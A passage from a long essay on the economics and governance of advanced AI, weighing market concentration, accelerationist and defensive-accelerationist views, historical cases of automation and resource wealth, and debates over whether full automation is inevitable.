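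The reply holds only if AI does not become a monopoly, and some economists have expected that it will. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, thought the market for the most capable models would tend towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two. Training a model is very expensive but answering another question costs little, much as a railway is expensive to build but cheap to run. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found that several levels of the industry were concentrated and warned that this puts private power in few hands.

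Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, make the best case against this. The world's best model is expensive to build but cheap to match six months later. OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a much better model, V3, for just over $5 million, not counting earlier research. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of ability halves every eight months, so a model that costs $1 billion today would cost $125 million in two years. Each further gain in ability also takes far more computing power than the last, so a company with a much smaller budget isn't far behind.

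They also doubt that AI companies will benefit from network effects, as Facebook did when each new user made it more attractive to others. Companies now improve models mainly by training them on problems in virtual environments that engineers build, so having the most users matters less. Even $1 billion for training is small compared with the more than $10 billion a year that a leading company could earn in 2025. They conclude that governments should leave the market for models alone for now, partly because the hope of some monopoly profit encourages innovation.

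This argument is convincing about prices but much less so about power. Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave out the markets for chips and cloud computing, where a few suppliers could still decide who gets to compete. They also describe a possible future in which AI companies have tiny profit margins and no monopoly, "and nonetheless are immensely powerful". Companies behind the leader can copy only what they can see or work out, so a leader that kept its best model for its own use would be harder to follow.

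A six-month lead may matter more in a conflict than in a market. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a small lead can grow even if everyone follows the same path, provided that growth speeds up. Suppose one company is six months ahead of another. If both double their capability once a year, the leader stays about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. But if the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the leader is twice as capable as the follower after 18 months and about five times as capable after 22 and a half. The accelerationist reply therefore depends on AI not speeding up its own development that sharply, or on bottlenecks such as chip production slowing the leader down.

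Competition also does little for people who have lost their income, because a hundred rival companies have no more reason to serve them than one has. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition causes the problem. The market accelerationists have a good answer to the fear that a single owner will control advanced AI, but not to the fear that owners in general will stop needing everyone else.

### Planners, regulators and the state

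Accelerationists distrust public control, the obvious alternative. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945) that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people and that no central office could collect it. Prices coordinate people's decisions instead. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people all over the world use less of it without having to know why. Andreessen adopts this argument in his manifesto and says the problem overwhelms any centralised economy. If that is right, a single authority directing AI would waste most of its value, and a society that left AI to the market would overtake the one under that authority.

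Hayek's argument against central planning is about how well planners run an economy. Machines that can share everything they know might make planning work better, though an economy full of such machines would also be harder to plan. But planners who run an economy badly can still keep power for a long time, as the Soviet Communist Party did for about seventy years. A ruler with an automated army could even leave prices and markets alone and control only the weapons and the data centres.

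Andreessen borrows the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" to argue against regulation. American Baptists supported restrictions on alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers benefited because the restrictions removed their legal competitors. In AI, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear the technology, and the bootleggers are companies that would profit if costly rules kept out newcomers. Andreessen thinks the bootleggers usually win. He points to the American banking reforms of 2010, after which the "too big to fail" banks grew even bigger.

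Regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, is a real danger, and a compulsory licence costing millions would favour large companies. But a safety test that applies only to the largest training runs leaves start-ups alone, and a duty to serve all customers on equal terms restricts the incumbents. Leaving the industry unregulated doesn't prevent capture either. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies* warns that AI companies could become powerful enough to determine how governments regulate them. If so, early rules that keep companies from growing too powerful would protect against capture.

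The accelerationists' most serious objection is that the state is already the greatest concentration of power. Companies can overcharge people or fire them, but governments can imprison them and send them to war. The political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated that governments killed about 170 million people between 1900 and 1987, not counting deaths in battle. Many historians think the figure is too high, but even by much lower estimates, no company has killed nearly as many people. On this view, giving governments control of AI would give the most dangerous institution the most powerful technology. Kulveit and colleagues partly agree, warning that relying on the state to fix the economy makes people more dependent on the state.

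Even without regulating AI, however, governments could still use it, because armies and police forces can buy it on the open market like anyone else. Protection against them has to come from constitutions, independent courts, elections and limits on surveillance, all of which are forms of governance. The objection is therefore a strong argument against a government monopoly on AI but a weak one against governance as a whole. A company could also become dangerous if it acquired the kind of force that only states have had.

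### Whether abundance makes the owner unimportant

In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, the blogger Scott Alexander suggested another reason to worry less. He argued that no country gained a lasting advantage from electricity or cars, because every developed country soon had both. If AI is like them, a lead won't change the balance of power much. If AI brings thousands of years of progress at once and still obeys its owners, there will be so much wealth that how it is divided hardly matters. He thought even Xi Jinping would then have no reason to put people in camps, because Xi did so out of fear of revolt and nobody could revolt against the owner of such a machine. Alexander was arguing against sacrificing safety to beat China, and he admitted that his argument depends on the owner not being "actively a sadist".

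The fact that nobody could revolt against an owner of advanced AI is reassuring only if the owner stays kind. Rulers have persecuted people for their religion or ancestry when those people posed no threat, and an owner who only wanted everyone to live virtuously could make billions miserable without being a sadist. People who win struggles for power aren't a random sample of humanity, and their successors may be worse.

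There is also a dangerous possibility between Alexander's two cases. AI might be capable enough to replace most workers and soldiers long before it makes land, energy and everything else abundant. An owner would then no longer need other people but would still have reasons to take what they have.

### Defensive accelerationism

Vitalik Buterin tried to address both sides' concerns with "d/acc", which he introduced in his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. The *d* can stand for defence, decentralisation or democracy. He agrees with accelerationists that delaying technology costs lives, and he shares their fear of central control. But he doesn't trust the market to choose which technologies come first, so he wants people to speed up those that make defence easier than attack.

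Buterin's case for d/acc, which favours defensive technology, is about politics as well as safety. He argues that people need a strong protector when attack is easy, and that the protector may then oppress them. Easy defence lets small groups look after themselves, as the Swiss did behind their mountains. His examples of defensive technology include vaccines and clean indoor air against engineered diseases, secure software against hackers, encryption against surveillance, and tools that help people who disagree to check claims together. In a series of Twitter polls, most of Buterin's respondents said they would rather delay advanced AI by ten years than let any single group monopolise it, though his followers are hardly typical of the public.

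Drago and Laine recommend much the same. They would first make the world harder to attack, partly because fear of catastrophe leads people to demand central control of AI. They would then spread AI widely and strengthen democratic institutions. Their plan is a good answer to anyone who thinks society must choose between giving everyone dangerous AI and giving one authority control of it all.

Defence is hard to separate from attack, though, since even a missile shield can protect an aggressor from retaliation. Defensive technology also often benefits people who haven't paid for it, as clean air in a public building does, so markets will probably supply too little and governments will have to fund some of it. It also doesn't restore the bargaining power that the dependence argument is about. Encryption, for example, may stop a government from reading your messages without making that government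 depend on you.

Buterin acknowledged in January 2025 that defence might not be ready in time if superintelligence comes soon. He suggested making the users, deployers and developers of AI liable for the harm it does. If that wasn't enough, he wanted the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a weekly authorisation. Each authorisation would cover every chip or none, so none of the three could shut down a rival's machines while keeping its friends' running. But the plan would work only if governments and chipmakers, including those that expect to be ahead, agreed to it first.

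## What earlier machines did for workers, owners and the public

Machines have replaced some workers in many societies, though no society has yet replaced all of them. A few societies have also grown rich from oil and minerals, which take little labour to extract. Their histories show who gained, how long the gains took and which laws made a difference.

### Engels' pause

Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, wrote in 1845 that English industrialists were growing rich on the misery of their workers. In *Engels’ pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen named a period of British history after him. Allen estimated that output per worker rose 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose only 12 percent. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose another 90 percent and real wages rose 123 percent. By these estimates, workers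 in 1900 produced about 2.8 times as much as in 1780, and their real wages were about 2.5 times as high.

Allen's yearly growth rates show when the gap opened and closed.

| Period | Output per worker | Real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Someone who started work at 15 in 1800 would have been 45 when average pay began to rise. Meanwhile, capital's share of national income rose from about 20 percent to over 40 percent by the middle of the century, and the yearly return on capital rose from about 10 percent to over 20 percent.

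In Allen's model, ending the pause required no change in the law. New machines made capital scarce and profitable. Owners saved and invested part of their profits, and by mid-century there was enough capital to make full use of the new technology, so wages rose along with output. On this account, the profits that increased inequality also financed the growth that later ended the pause, which is a good argument for patience. But that argument holds only if adding machines makes workers more valuable, which would no longer be true in Trammell and Patel's scenario.

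Historians disagree about how bad the pause was. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, corrected Allen's 46 percent to 39 and pointed out that Allen's own price index puts the rise in wages at 18 percent rather than 12. Other estimates of wage growth over the same 60 years are much higher. The series in *Unreal wages* (Humphries and Weisdorf, 2019) rises 35 percent. It uses the pay of workers hired by the year, which avoids guessing how many days a labourer worked. The economic historian Gregory Clark's series rises 46.5 percent, which would mean that wages grew faster than output and there was no pause. Part of the dispute is about the price of bread. Clark infers it from the price of wheat, while Allen uses recorded prices for a standard loaf, which seems safer.

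Using Allen's wage figures, Crafts found that the labour share rose slightly, from 56 percent in 1800 to 60 percent in 1860, whereas Allen had it falling to 44 percent. Crafts found a rise because British manufactures such as cotton cloth were getting cheaper, so wages rose faster relative to the prices employers received for their goods than relative to the prices workers paid for food and rent. Profits also took a growing share of income, but at the expense of landowners, whose share fell from 22 percent in 1770 to 8.5 percent in 1860.

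By Crafts's figures, output per worker rose 44 percent between 1770 and 1840, while workers' purchasing power rose 27 percent. The gap had nearly closed by 1850. Workers waited so long for gains mainly because output per worker grew by less than 0.4 percent a year before 1830, which left little to share. The population was also growing fast, which in earlier centuries would probably have cut wages by about a quarter.

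Atkinson (2025), in *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, uses findings like these to argue that the pause is a poor reason to slow AI. He adds that bad harvests and debts from the Napoleonic Wars held incomes down. He is right that Allen's numbers aren't settled. But Crafts's revision is less reassuring about AI than it looks, because if AI makes output grow quickly, there will be plenty to share from the start, and slow growth won't explain stagnant wages.

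### The handloom weavers

Averages don't show what happened to particular trades. The economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery "did not lessen the demand for labor", but two years later he added a chapter to his main book saying he had changed his mind. In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) suspect that the fate of Britain's cotton weavers persuaded him.

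Machines helped handloom weavers at first. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of work, and by about 1795 it took 300 hours. The cheap yarn had to be woven, and weavers did so well that many former spinners joined them. In 1806 a handloom weaver earned 240 old pence a week, about twice a factory worker's pay. Weavers' weekly pay fell to 99 pence by 1820 and 75 pence by 1830. A parliamentary committee calculated that a weaver's weekly income bought on average 281 pounds of provisions around 1800 and 103 pounds around 1820.

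Acemoglu and Johnson blame the power loom for the fall in handloom weavers' pay, but their own figures suggest that it was not the main cause at first. Pay had already fallen by more than half by 1820, when factories employed only 11,000 weavers and 240,000 people still worked at handlooms. The trade was easy to learn and cheap to enter, so people kept joining it even as pay fell. The power loom better explains why pay never recovered. By the mid-1820s it worked up to seven and a half times as fast as a handloom, and by 1862 only about 3,000 handloom weavers were left.

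By 1820 factory workers earned about 25 percent more than handloom weavers, yet most weavers kept working at home, partly because jobs elsewhere were scarce and partly because many didn't want to give up control of their time. The historian E. P. Thompson described families who worked together, talked and sang at the loom, and chose when to eat. Factory owners set the hours and watched the workers, and some agreed not to hire anyone who had quit a neighbouring mill. Moving to a factory could therefore mean losing control over one's life, even when it paid better. Sanitation was also poor in parts of Manchester, where 33 toilets served more than 7,000 people.

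### New tasks and bargaining power

Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who later shared a Nobel prize in economics, built a general theory on cases like this in their book *Power and Progress* (2023). In their account, a machine that only takes over people's tasks can raise output while lowering the demand for labour. Workers do better if technology also creates tasks that need people, or makes an industry grow so much that it hires more of them. They also argue that even when workers become more productive, their pay and conditions may not improve unless they have the power to bargain together, vote or find another employer.

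Britain's history supports the first part fairly well. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that new tasks became important with the railways of the 1830s and widespread after about 1850, as industry began to need more designers, repairers and clerks. Crafts's evidence suggests the change began earlier. Lower-middle-class families, many of them in new kinds of work, grew from 8.6 percent of all families in 1798 to 15.4 percent in 1846.

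The timing fits the second part less well. Fewer than 10 percent of men could vote before 1832, and in 1819 troops attacked a crowd of perhaps 60,000 people demanding reform in Manchester. But wages were already rising by the 1840s, and most working men in the towns got the vote only in 1867, and those in the countryside in 1884, so votes can't explain why wages began to rise. They may help explain why wages grew faster than output after 1860, when unions were also gaining legal protection, and they explain much better why Parliament limited working hours and child labour.

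Workers have also gained without political power. The economist Paul Seabright, reviewing the book for the TLS (2023), pointed out that peasants' wages in Western Europe rose substantially after the Black Death, though they had no vote and their lords were still in charge. Landowners had to compete for workers because so many people had died. Wages fell again more than a century later because the population grew.

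In Noahpinion's *Book review*, Noah Smith makes a similar objection with modern examples. China and Bangladesh built textile industries with machines descended from the British ones, and wages in China rose sharply while incomes in Bangladesh tripled after 1990. Chinese workers had no free elections or independent unions, but a growing number of employers needed them. Rising pay didn't make the work safe, however. More than 1,100 people died when the Rana Plaza garment building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013, and factories there became safer largely because unions and foreign brands then signed a binding agreement.

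Smith also accuses Acemoglu and Johnson of inferring what a technology did from what happened to wages afterwards. They credit the telegraph with creating jobs, for example, but it also replaced messengers. This is a serious weakness, because the theory can't predict much if people can classify a machine only after seeing its effects. Smith concludes that governments should not try to pick worker-friendly inventions, which is half of Acemoglu and Johnson's programme. He would rather governments shared the gains by taxing income from capital to subsidise wages.

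### The cotton gin

The cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from its seeds, is the hardest case for the view that productivity helps everyone. According to Prologue Magazine's *Eli Whitney’s Patent for the Cotton Gin* (2004), a worker needed several hours to clean one pound of short-staple cotton by hand, while Whitney's gin, patented in 1794, could clean as much as 50 pounds a day. Whitney had thought that saving so much labour might help to end slavery.

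Instead, growing cotton became so profitable that planters wanted more land and more people to work it. The United States had 697,624 enslaved people in 1790, 1,191,362 in 1810 and nearly four million in 1860. Slaveholders and traders moved about a million of them to the new cotton lands of the South and West, often separating families. *Productivity Growth and the Regional Dynamics of Antebellum Southern Development* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2010) found that cotton output grew sixtyfold between 1800 and 1860 and output per worker fourfold. In the newer cotton states, an average picker gathered 42 pounds a day in 1811 and 126 pounds in 1861.

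The first part of Acemoglu and Johnson's theory implies that the gin should have been good for workers. It took over one task and greatly increased the demand for labour in all the others, which people still did by hand, as Baptist (2019) stresses in *Toward a Political Economy of Slave Labor*. A free worker who became four times as productive could have asked for a raise or left, but the law gave the value of enslaved people's labour to the slaveholder. Higher demand raised the price of an enslaved person and made owners more determined to keep slavery.

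Historians dispute some of this story. AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney’s cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* notes that simpler gins had existed for centuries, and tentatively doubts that Whitney's caused a large sudden fall in costs. Olmstead and Rhode credit the faster picking mainly to new varieties of cotton, bred from seeds that a planter brought back from Mexico in 1806, while Baptist has argued that planters used torture to force people to work faster. On either account of what raised productivity, the people doing the work received almost none of the gain.

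An accelerationist can fairly reply that slavery was the opposite of a free market, because enslaved people didn't agree to any exchange. That defends the theory of free exchange, but it also means the benefit depends on a legal rule that people own their own labour. It took a civil war and a constitutional amendment, not the cotton market, to establish that rule. Until then, buyers in Britain and New England enjoyed cheaper cloth.

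### Two centuries of growth

Over a longer period, the case for technology is very strong. According to Econlib, economists still debate when the industrial revolution made ordinary people better off, but none seriously disputes that it did. The Maddison Project's historical statistics put average world income at about 14 times its 1820 level, after inflation. Our World in Data estimates that global life expectancy rose from 32 years in 1900 to 73 in 2023, and that the share of children who die before age five has fallen from over 40 percent in 1800 to about 4 percent. A weaver's great-grandchildren were better off than most factory owners of 1820 in some ways, such as their chance of surviving an infection.

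In *Power and Progress*, her 2023 review for the Cato Institute, the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey credits markets rather than the state with the increase in income, which she puts at 3,000 percent. In her account, high profits attract competitors, who copy the successful firm and lower prices until most of the gain reaches customers. Department stores, for example, made fortunes for their founders until suburban shops and then online sellers took their customers. She also asks how officials would know which technologies to favour.

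In cotton, competition did make cloth far cheaper and erode most of the mill owners' early advantages. But cheap cloth did little for a family that spent about 30 percent of its budget on bread and flour, which is one reason workers' purchasing power lagged behind output. Markets also needed customers with money, and the gains reached most people because most had wages to spend.

China is the best evidence for McCloskey's side. After the government began allowing private farming and business in 1978, hundreds of millions of people escaped extreme poverty under the same ruling party that had kept them poor. Her claim that the state contributed nothing is harder to defend, because every rich country built public schools, courts and sewers as it grew.

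It is hard to divide the credit for longer lives between economic growth and public action. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimated in 1998 that life expectancy in Britain's large provincial cities fell from about 35 years in the 1820s to about 29 in the 1830s. It did not properly recover until the 1870s, when cities were investing heavily in water and sewers. David Cutler and Grant Miller calculated in 2005 that clean water accounted for nearly half the fall in death rates in major American cities in the early 20th century, but a 2022 re-examination by Mark Anderson, Kerwin Kofi Charles and Daniel Rees found a much smaller effect. Growth also helped people survive by improving their diets. Most likely, growth provided the resources for longer lives, and public action determined how soon people in crowded cities benefited.

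### Oil and other wealth that needs few workers

In all these cases, owners still needed workers. Oil is a closer comparison for AI in that respect. Many countries with valuable resources have grown more slowly than countries without them, which economists call the resource curse. The theory of an intelligence curse draws on this idea.

In "Institutions and the Resource Curse" (2006), Halvor Mehlum, Karl Moene and Ragnar Torvik tested whether institutions explain the difference. They reasoned that ambitious people can get rich either by producing something or by grabbing what others have produced. Where courts are weak and officials corrupt, a resource boom makes grabbing more attractive and draws talented people away from business. Where the law protects producers, the same boom adds to national income.

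They compared the growth of 87 countries between 1965 and 1990, rating each country's institutions from 0 to 1 for the rule of law, corruption, the quality of its officials and the risk that the government would seize property or break contracts. In their main estimate, resources change yearly growth, in percentage points, by

R × (−14.34 + 15.40 × I)

where R is the share of raw materials exports in national income and I is the rating of the institutions. If R is 0.2 and I is 0.4, growth is about 1.6 points a year lower, which over 25 years leaves the country about a third poorer than it would have been. The effect disappears when I reaches 0.93, a level that only 15 of the 87 countries had.

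The result is only suggestive. The ratings of institutions date from the 1980s, so weak institutions may be partly a result of slow growth as well as a cause of it. Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte objected in 2008 that a high share of raw materials in exports may just mean that war or bad government has ruined other industries. When they measured resources in the ground instead, they found that countries with more resources grew faster. The original result is also about growth, and a country can grow quickly without sharing the proceeds.

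Norway shared its oil wealth with the public. Its government claimed the seabed for the state in 1963, six years before anyone found a large oil field there. It taxes oil profits at 78 percent and puts the state's oil income into a fund, which received its first deposit in 1996. At the end of 2024, the fund was worth about $1.7 trillion, or roughly $310,000 for every resident. Governments aim to spend only the fund's expected return, about 3 percent a year, and Norwegians benefit through public services rather than cheques.

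Alaska's voters created the state's Permanent Fund in 1976, and since 1982 nearly every resident, including children, has received an equal yearly dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 in recent years. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the payments had no effect on total employment, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. But the dividend has proved easy to cut. In 2016, when oil prices were low, the governor vetoed about half of the money for it. Alaska's supreme court upheld the veto the next year, ruling that the constitution protects the fund but not the payments. Anyone who proposes to support people with dividends from AI would need a better way to protect the payments when a government is short of money.

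Nigeria earned about $350 billion from oil between 1965 and 2000, in 1995 prices, according to Xavier Sala-i-Martin and Arvind Subramanian (2003). Average income was about $1,100 in both 1970 and 2000. They estimate from patchy surveys that the share of people living on less than a dollar a day rose from 36 percent to nearly 70 percent over that period. Military rulers controlled the oil revenue for most of that time, and much of it was lost to waste and corruption.

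Norway and Alaska had elections, courts and competent officials before they had oil, so their success doesn't show that a country can build good institutions after the money arrives. Botswana, a more encouraging case, was one of the poorest countries in the world when it became independent in 1966. It found diamonds the next year and then grew faster than almost any other country for three decades. It held regular elections and shared ownership of the mines with the diamond company De Beers, but it remains very unequal.

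Qatar complicates the argument that people get a share only if rulers need them. Its citizens receive free health care, free schooling and well-paid government jobs, although the country's wealth needs little of their labour and they can't vote their ruler out. But they are only about a tenth of the population, and the migrants who do most of the work get far less. Even the citizens have little control over their position, because their comfort depends on the ruling family's choices.

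Norway's oil policy would be harder to copy with AI. Norway could charge a 78 percent tax and still attract drillers because a company can't move an oil field to a country with lower taxes, whereas it can build its next data centre elsewhere. Oil states also still need people to staff their armies, police forces and ministries, and oil is valuable only because workers and businesses in other countries buy it. In recent years, Norway's fund has paid for roughly a quarter of the government's budget, and taxpayers still cover much of the rest.

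### Machines that do all the work

Ricardo wrote in a letter in June 1821 that "if machinery could do all the work that labor now does ..." Restrepo's model is less bleak, because people could still earn the cost of the compute that would replace them. Neither economist had a real example of such an economy to study.

Where free workers gained from new machines, there was still valuable work that the machines could not do. Weavers were needed to turn machine-spun yarn into cloth, railways needed clerks and drivers, and Chinese factories needed people to run them. Ricardo, Marx and many later pessimists expected wages to stagnate permanently, but they were wrong because employers kept finding new uses for people. This record is good evidence that today's AI, which can do only some of the work people do, need not impoverish workers in general, though it may ruin particular trades for a generation.

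The history of earlier machines is a much weaker guide to full automation. New tasks would no longer help workers, as they do in the first part of Acemoglu and Johnson's theory, because machines could do those tasks too. Competition for scarce labour, which helped medieval peasants and Chinese factory workers, would also disappear. People would have to rely on property, votes and the goodwill of owners. Oil states are the nearest precedent, but even their governments have always needed many people to carry out orders.

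## Whether societies have chosen or stopped technologies

If full automation would leave most people dependent on votes and other people's goodwill, a society might prefer to stop short of it. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, who founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, think no society can stop short. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they argue that physical limits and economic incentives have largely settled the future of civilisation. They compare humanity to "a roaring stream flowing into a valley", which people can obstruct but not keep from reaching the valley floor.

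They describe technology as a "tech tree", in which each invention depends on earlier ones, as the telescope depends on ground lenses. They argue that people discover this tree rather than design it, and infer that societies can't refuse a technology that gives its users a quick and overwhelming advantage. Full automation would give such an advantage, they argue, so it is inevitable. They also consider it desirable because it would bring abundance and cures for disease, and they conclude that people should speed it up.

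That last piece of advice makes sense only if people can affect when automation arrives. Barnett and colleagues accept this, and concede that governments may be able to delay or regulate a technology even if they can't forgo it. A society might influence whether a technology appears, when it appears, what form it takes and who may use it. The claim of inevitability is mostly about the first of these, while most proposals for governing AI are about the other three.

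### Inventions made twice

The best evidence for a fixed tech tree is how often people have invented the same thing independently. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France, neither knowing of the other, both worked out how to make aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain first ran their jet engines about a month apart in 1937. On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed papers for an almost identical design the same day. The sociologist Robert K. Merton thought multiple independent discoveries were the normal pattern in science, and that discoveries made by only one person needed explaining.

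This shows that individual inventors rarely matter much. If Bell had given up, Americans would still have had telephones at about the same time. Similarly, an AI engineer who resigns in protest probably delays AI development very little.

Repeated invention is weaker evidence about whole societies, because these inventors worked under similar conditions. Hall and Héroult drew on the same chemistry, and both needed the electric generators that engineers had recently improved. Whittle and von Ohain lived in countries that were rearming. A list of things that people invented twice also leaves out anything they could have invented but never did, so it doesn't show how often that happens.

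Barnett and colleagues compare the Aztecs and the Spanish as societies that shared no science. When Hernán Cortés arrived in Mexico in 1519, the peoples of the Americas and Europe had been separated for more than 10,000 years. Yet both the Aztecs and the Spanish had irrigated fields, street grids, currency, hereditary nobles, tax officials and professional armies. Not all the parallels in the essay are independent, since Spain got its zero from India through the Arab world.

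Luke Drago, who co-wrote *The Intelligence Curse*, answers the essay step by step in *Technocalvinism*. He points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. Some historians explain this by the lack of animals to pull carts. Drago replies that people could have pushed wheelbarrows, and that the Incas, who had llamas, loaded goods onto the animals' backs. He adds that builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years, and that Greek craftsmen built an astronomical computer in the second century BC that nobody matched until at least the fourteenth century AD.

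These cases refute the claim that inventions follow quickly whenever the conditions are right. They are weaker evidence against the idea that useful technologies are eventually adopted, since Mexico did later adopt the wheel. But the delay mattered greatly to people at the time. Spain had steel, guns and ocean-going ships first, which helped it conquer Mexico. Even if all societies eventually develop the same technologies, a society's fate can depend on how far along it is when it meets a rival.

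### Bombs, codes and clones

Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that governments have restricted some technologies, but argue that societies can easily give up technologies that have good substitutes. Countries can do without nuclear power, for example, because they can burn coal or gas. Nothing substitutes for nuclear weapons, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop them. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and promoted a chip with a back door for the authorities. That policy collapsed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet.

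Nuclear weapons are a better example of restraint than the essay suggests. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Nine have them today, although many more could build them. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. The world had about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 now, and no country has used one in war since 1945. Luck played a part, as false alarms have come close to starting a war. Still, governments have had considerable success in limiting which countries have nuclear weapons, though they failed to stop the weapons from being developed.

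Encryption was harder to control than nuclear weapons because anyone can copy a program, whereas a bomb needs uranium or plutonium from large plants that are difficult to hide. Training a leading AI model similarly takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make, but once the model's weights are public, anyone can copy it as they could an encryption program. A government therefore has a much better chance of controlling an AI model before its weights are released than afterwards.

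Societies appear to have refused human cloning. Biologists cloned a sheep in 1996, but there is still no confirmed case of a cloned person. Barnett and colleagues argue that one generation of restraint proves little about whether societies can refuse a technology, because cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage.

Drago objects that this makes the theory unfalsifiable. A technology's arrival counts as proof that it gave a decisive advantage, and people holding it back counts as proof that it didn't. The objection is fair as the essay stands, but a determinist could answer it by judging the size of the advantage before the outcome is known.

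Biological weapons offer a rough test of whether governments can stop a technology. The United States gave them up in 1969, partly because its officials saw little military use for them, and most major powers signed a treaty banning them in 1972. Soviet leaders expected more from these weapons, and after signing the treaty they secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The treaty had no inspections, unlike later agreements on nuclear missiles. This case supports the founders of Mechanize on one important point, that a promise nobody can check is unlikely to restrain a government that expects a decisive advantage from breaking it.

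### How competition narrows the choice

Allan Dafoe, who works on AI governance at Google DeepMind, defends a more careful form of determinism. Historians who reject determinism say that technology only opens a door. In a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe agreed, but added that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". People can ignore a new technology, he argued, until some group uses it to gain an advantage, and then everyone else must adopt it or lose resources to that group. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad found support for this in two centuries of data, which showed that countries adopted new technologies faster when power was spread among competing states than when a few states dominated.

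Dafoe's account explains much of the mixed record. The Aztecs, for example, could manage without carts because none of their neighbours had them either. It also explains why historians disagree. Those who study a single invention closely, such as the bicycle, find people arguing over rival designs without knowing which will win, while those who compare centuries find steady trends that nobody seems to have chosen. Dafoe worries that reformers who overlook competition will waste their effort because the system will fully offset it.

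But competition favours whatever helps a group win, which may not be good for its members. Dafoe mentions the spread of farming, which seems to have left the typical person less healthy for thousands of years and brought more inequality and war. Farmers displaced hunter-gatherers anyway because they could feed more people from the same land. Determinism is therefore awkward for accelerationists, because the more competition drives technology, the less we can infer from its success about whether it improves people's lives.

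The strength of competition can also change. A company that stops alone falls behind, but rivals who can check on one another may be able to stop together. In 1987 governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and restricted trade in them with countries that did not join. A determinist can fairly say that available substitutes made this easy, but states now have treaties, inspectors and international courts that barely existed two centuries ago, and AI might make agreements easier to monitor. The Mechanize essay treats humanity's poor coordination as permanent without giving a reason.

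### Changing the order of inventions

Drago thinks people have the most influence over the order in which technologies arrive. This is the idea behind differential technological development, which Bostrom proposed in 2002. Drago argues that people can build stronger defenses without building stronger weapons.

Drago's main example is renewable energy. Governments subsidised solar and wind power when they were too expensive to compete, and manufacturers learned to make the equipment more cheaply as they made more of it. Solar and wind now compete with fossil fuels on price. Renewables produce about a third of all electricity, which Drago overstates as close to half, a figure nearer their share of generating capacity. A third is still remarkable for technologies that the market would have neglected for much longer without subsidies. But many energy sources can substitute for one another, so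 Barnett and colleagues would expect people to have a choice in this case.

Racing to the moon was a choice that made less commercial sense. The American government landed people there in 1969, decades before any company would have tried, and became a reliable customer for the makers of early computer chips along the way. But nobody has walked on the moon since 1972. Public money can make a technology arrive much earlier, but the funding has to continue until the technology can support itself.

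Drago wants a similar effort for AI that assists people instead of replacing them. Barnett and colleagues think such tools will lose to AI that replaces people in the long run. They point out that a person using a vacuum cleaner has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. Drago replies that far more people want to keep their jobs than there are companies buying automation, so firms selling to those people would get more feedback and could improve their products faster. He also proposes personal AI systems that use what only their owner knows, and narrow systems, like the protein-structure program AlphaFold, that could speed up medicine without replacing everyone.

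This plan is reasonable for the next few years but doubtful in the long run. Drago admits that the market for assistive tools would shrink if automation took away customers' incomes. His case also relied on AI agents being weak in 2025, and they have improved a great deal since. In chess, people working with computers could beat computers alone for a while, but the best programs now gain little or nothing from a human partner. A delay would still give people more time to use the bargaining power they have.

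Both sides have a commercial interest in their position. The Mechanize essay ends with an advertisement for software engineers, and Drago's company, Workshop Labs, is building the personal AI he recommends. Mechanize can consistently recruit people while claiming that the result is certain to come, because its founders openly say they want to bring it sooner. Drago thinks the recruiting undermines that claim, since nobody needs to work for a certain result.

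### Whether the inevitable would be good

The essay gives only a few paragraphs to the claim that full automation is desirable, though this claim matters most to the people affected. Barnett himself warned in the Epoch AI essay that wages could fall below subsistence. Mechanize answers in a later post, which Drago quotes, that people could live on investments, charity and government support. It argues that rich people would already have abolished progressive taxes and welfare programmes if they had the power to.

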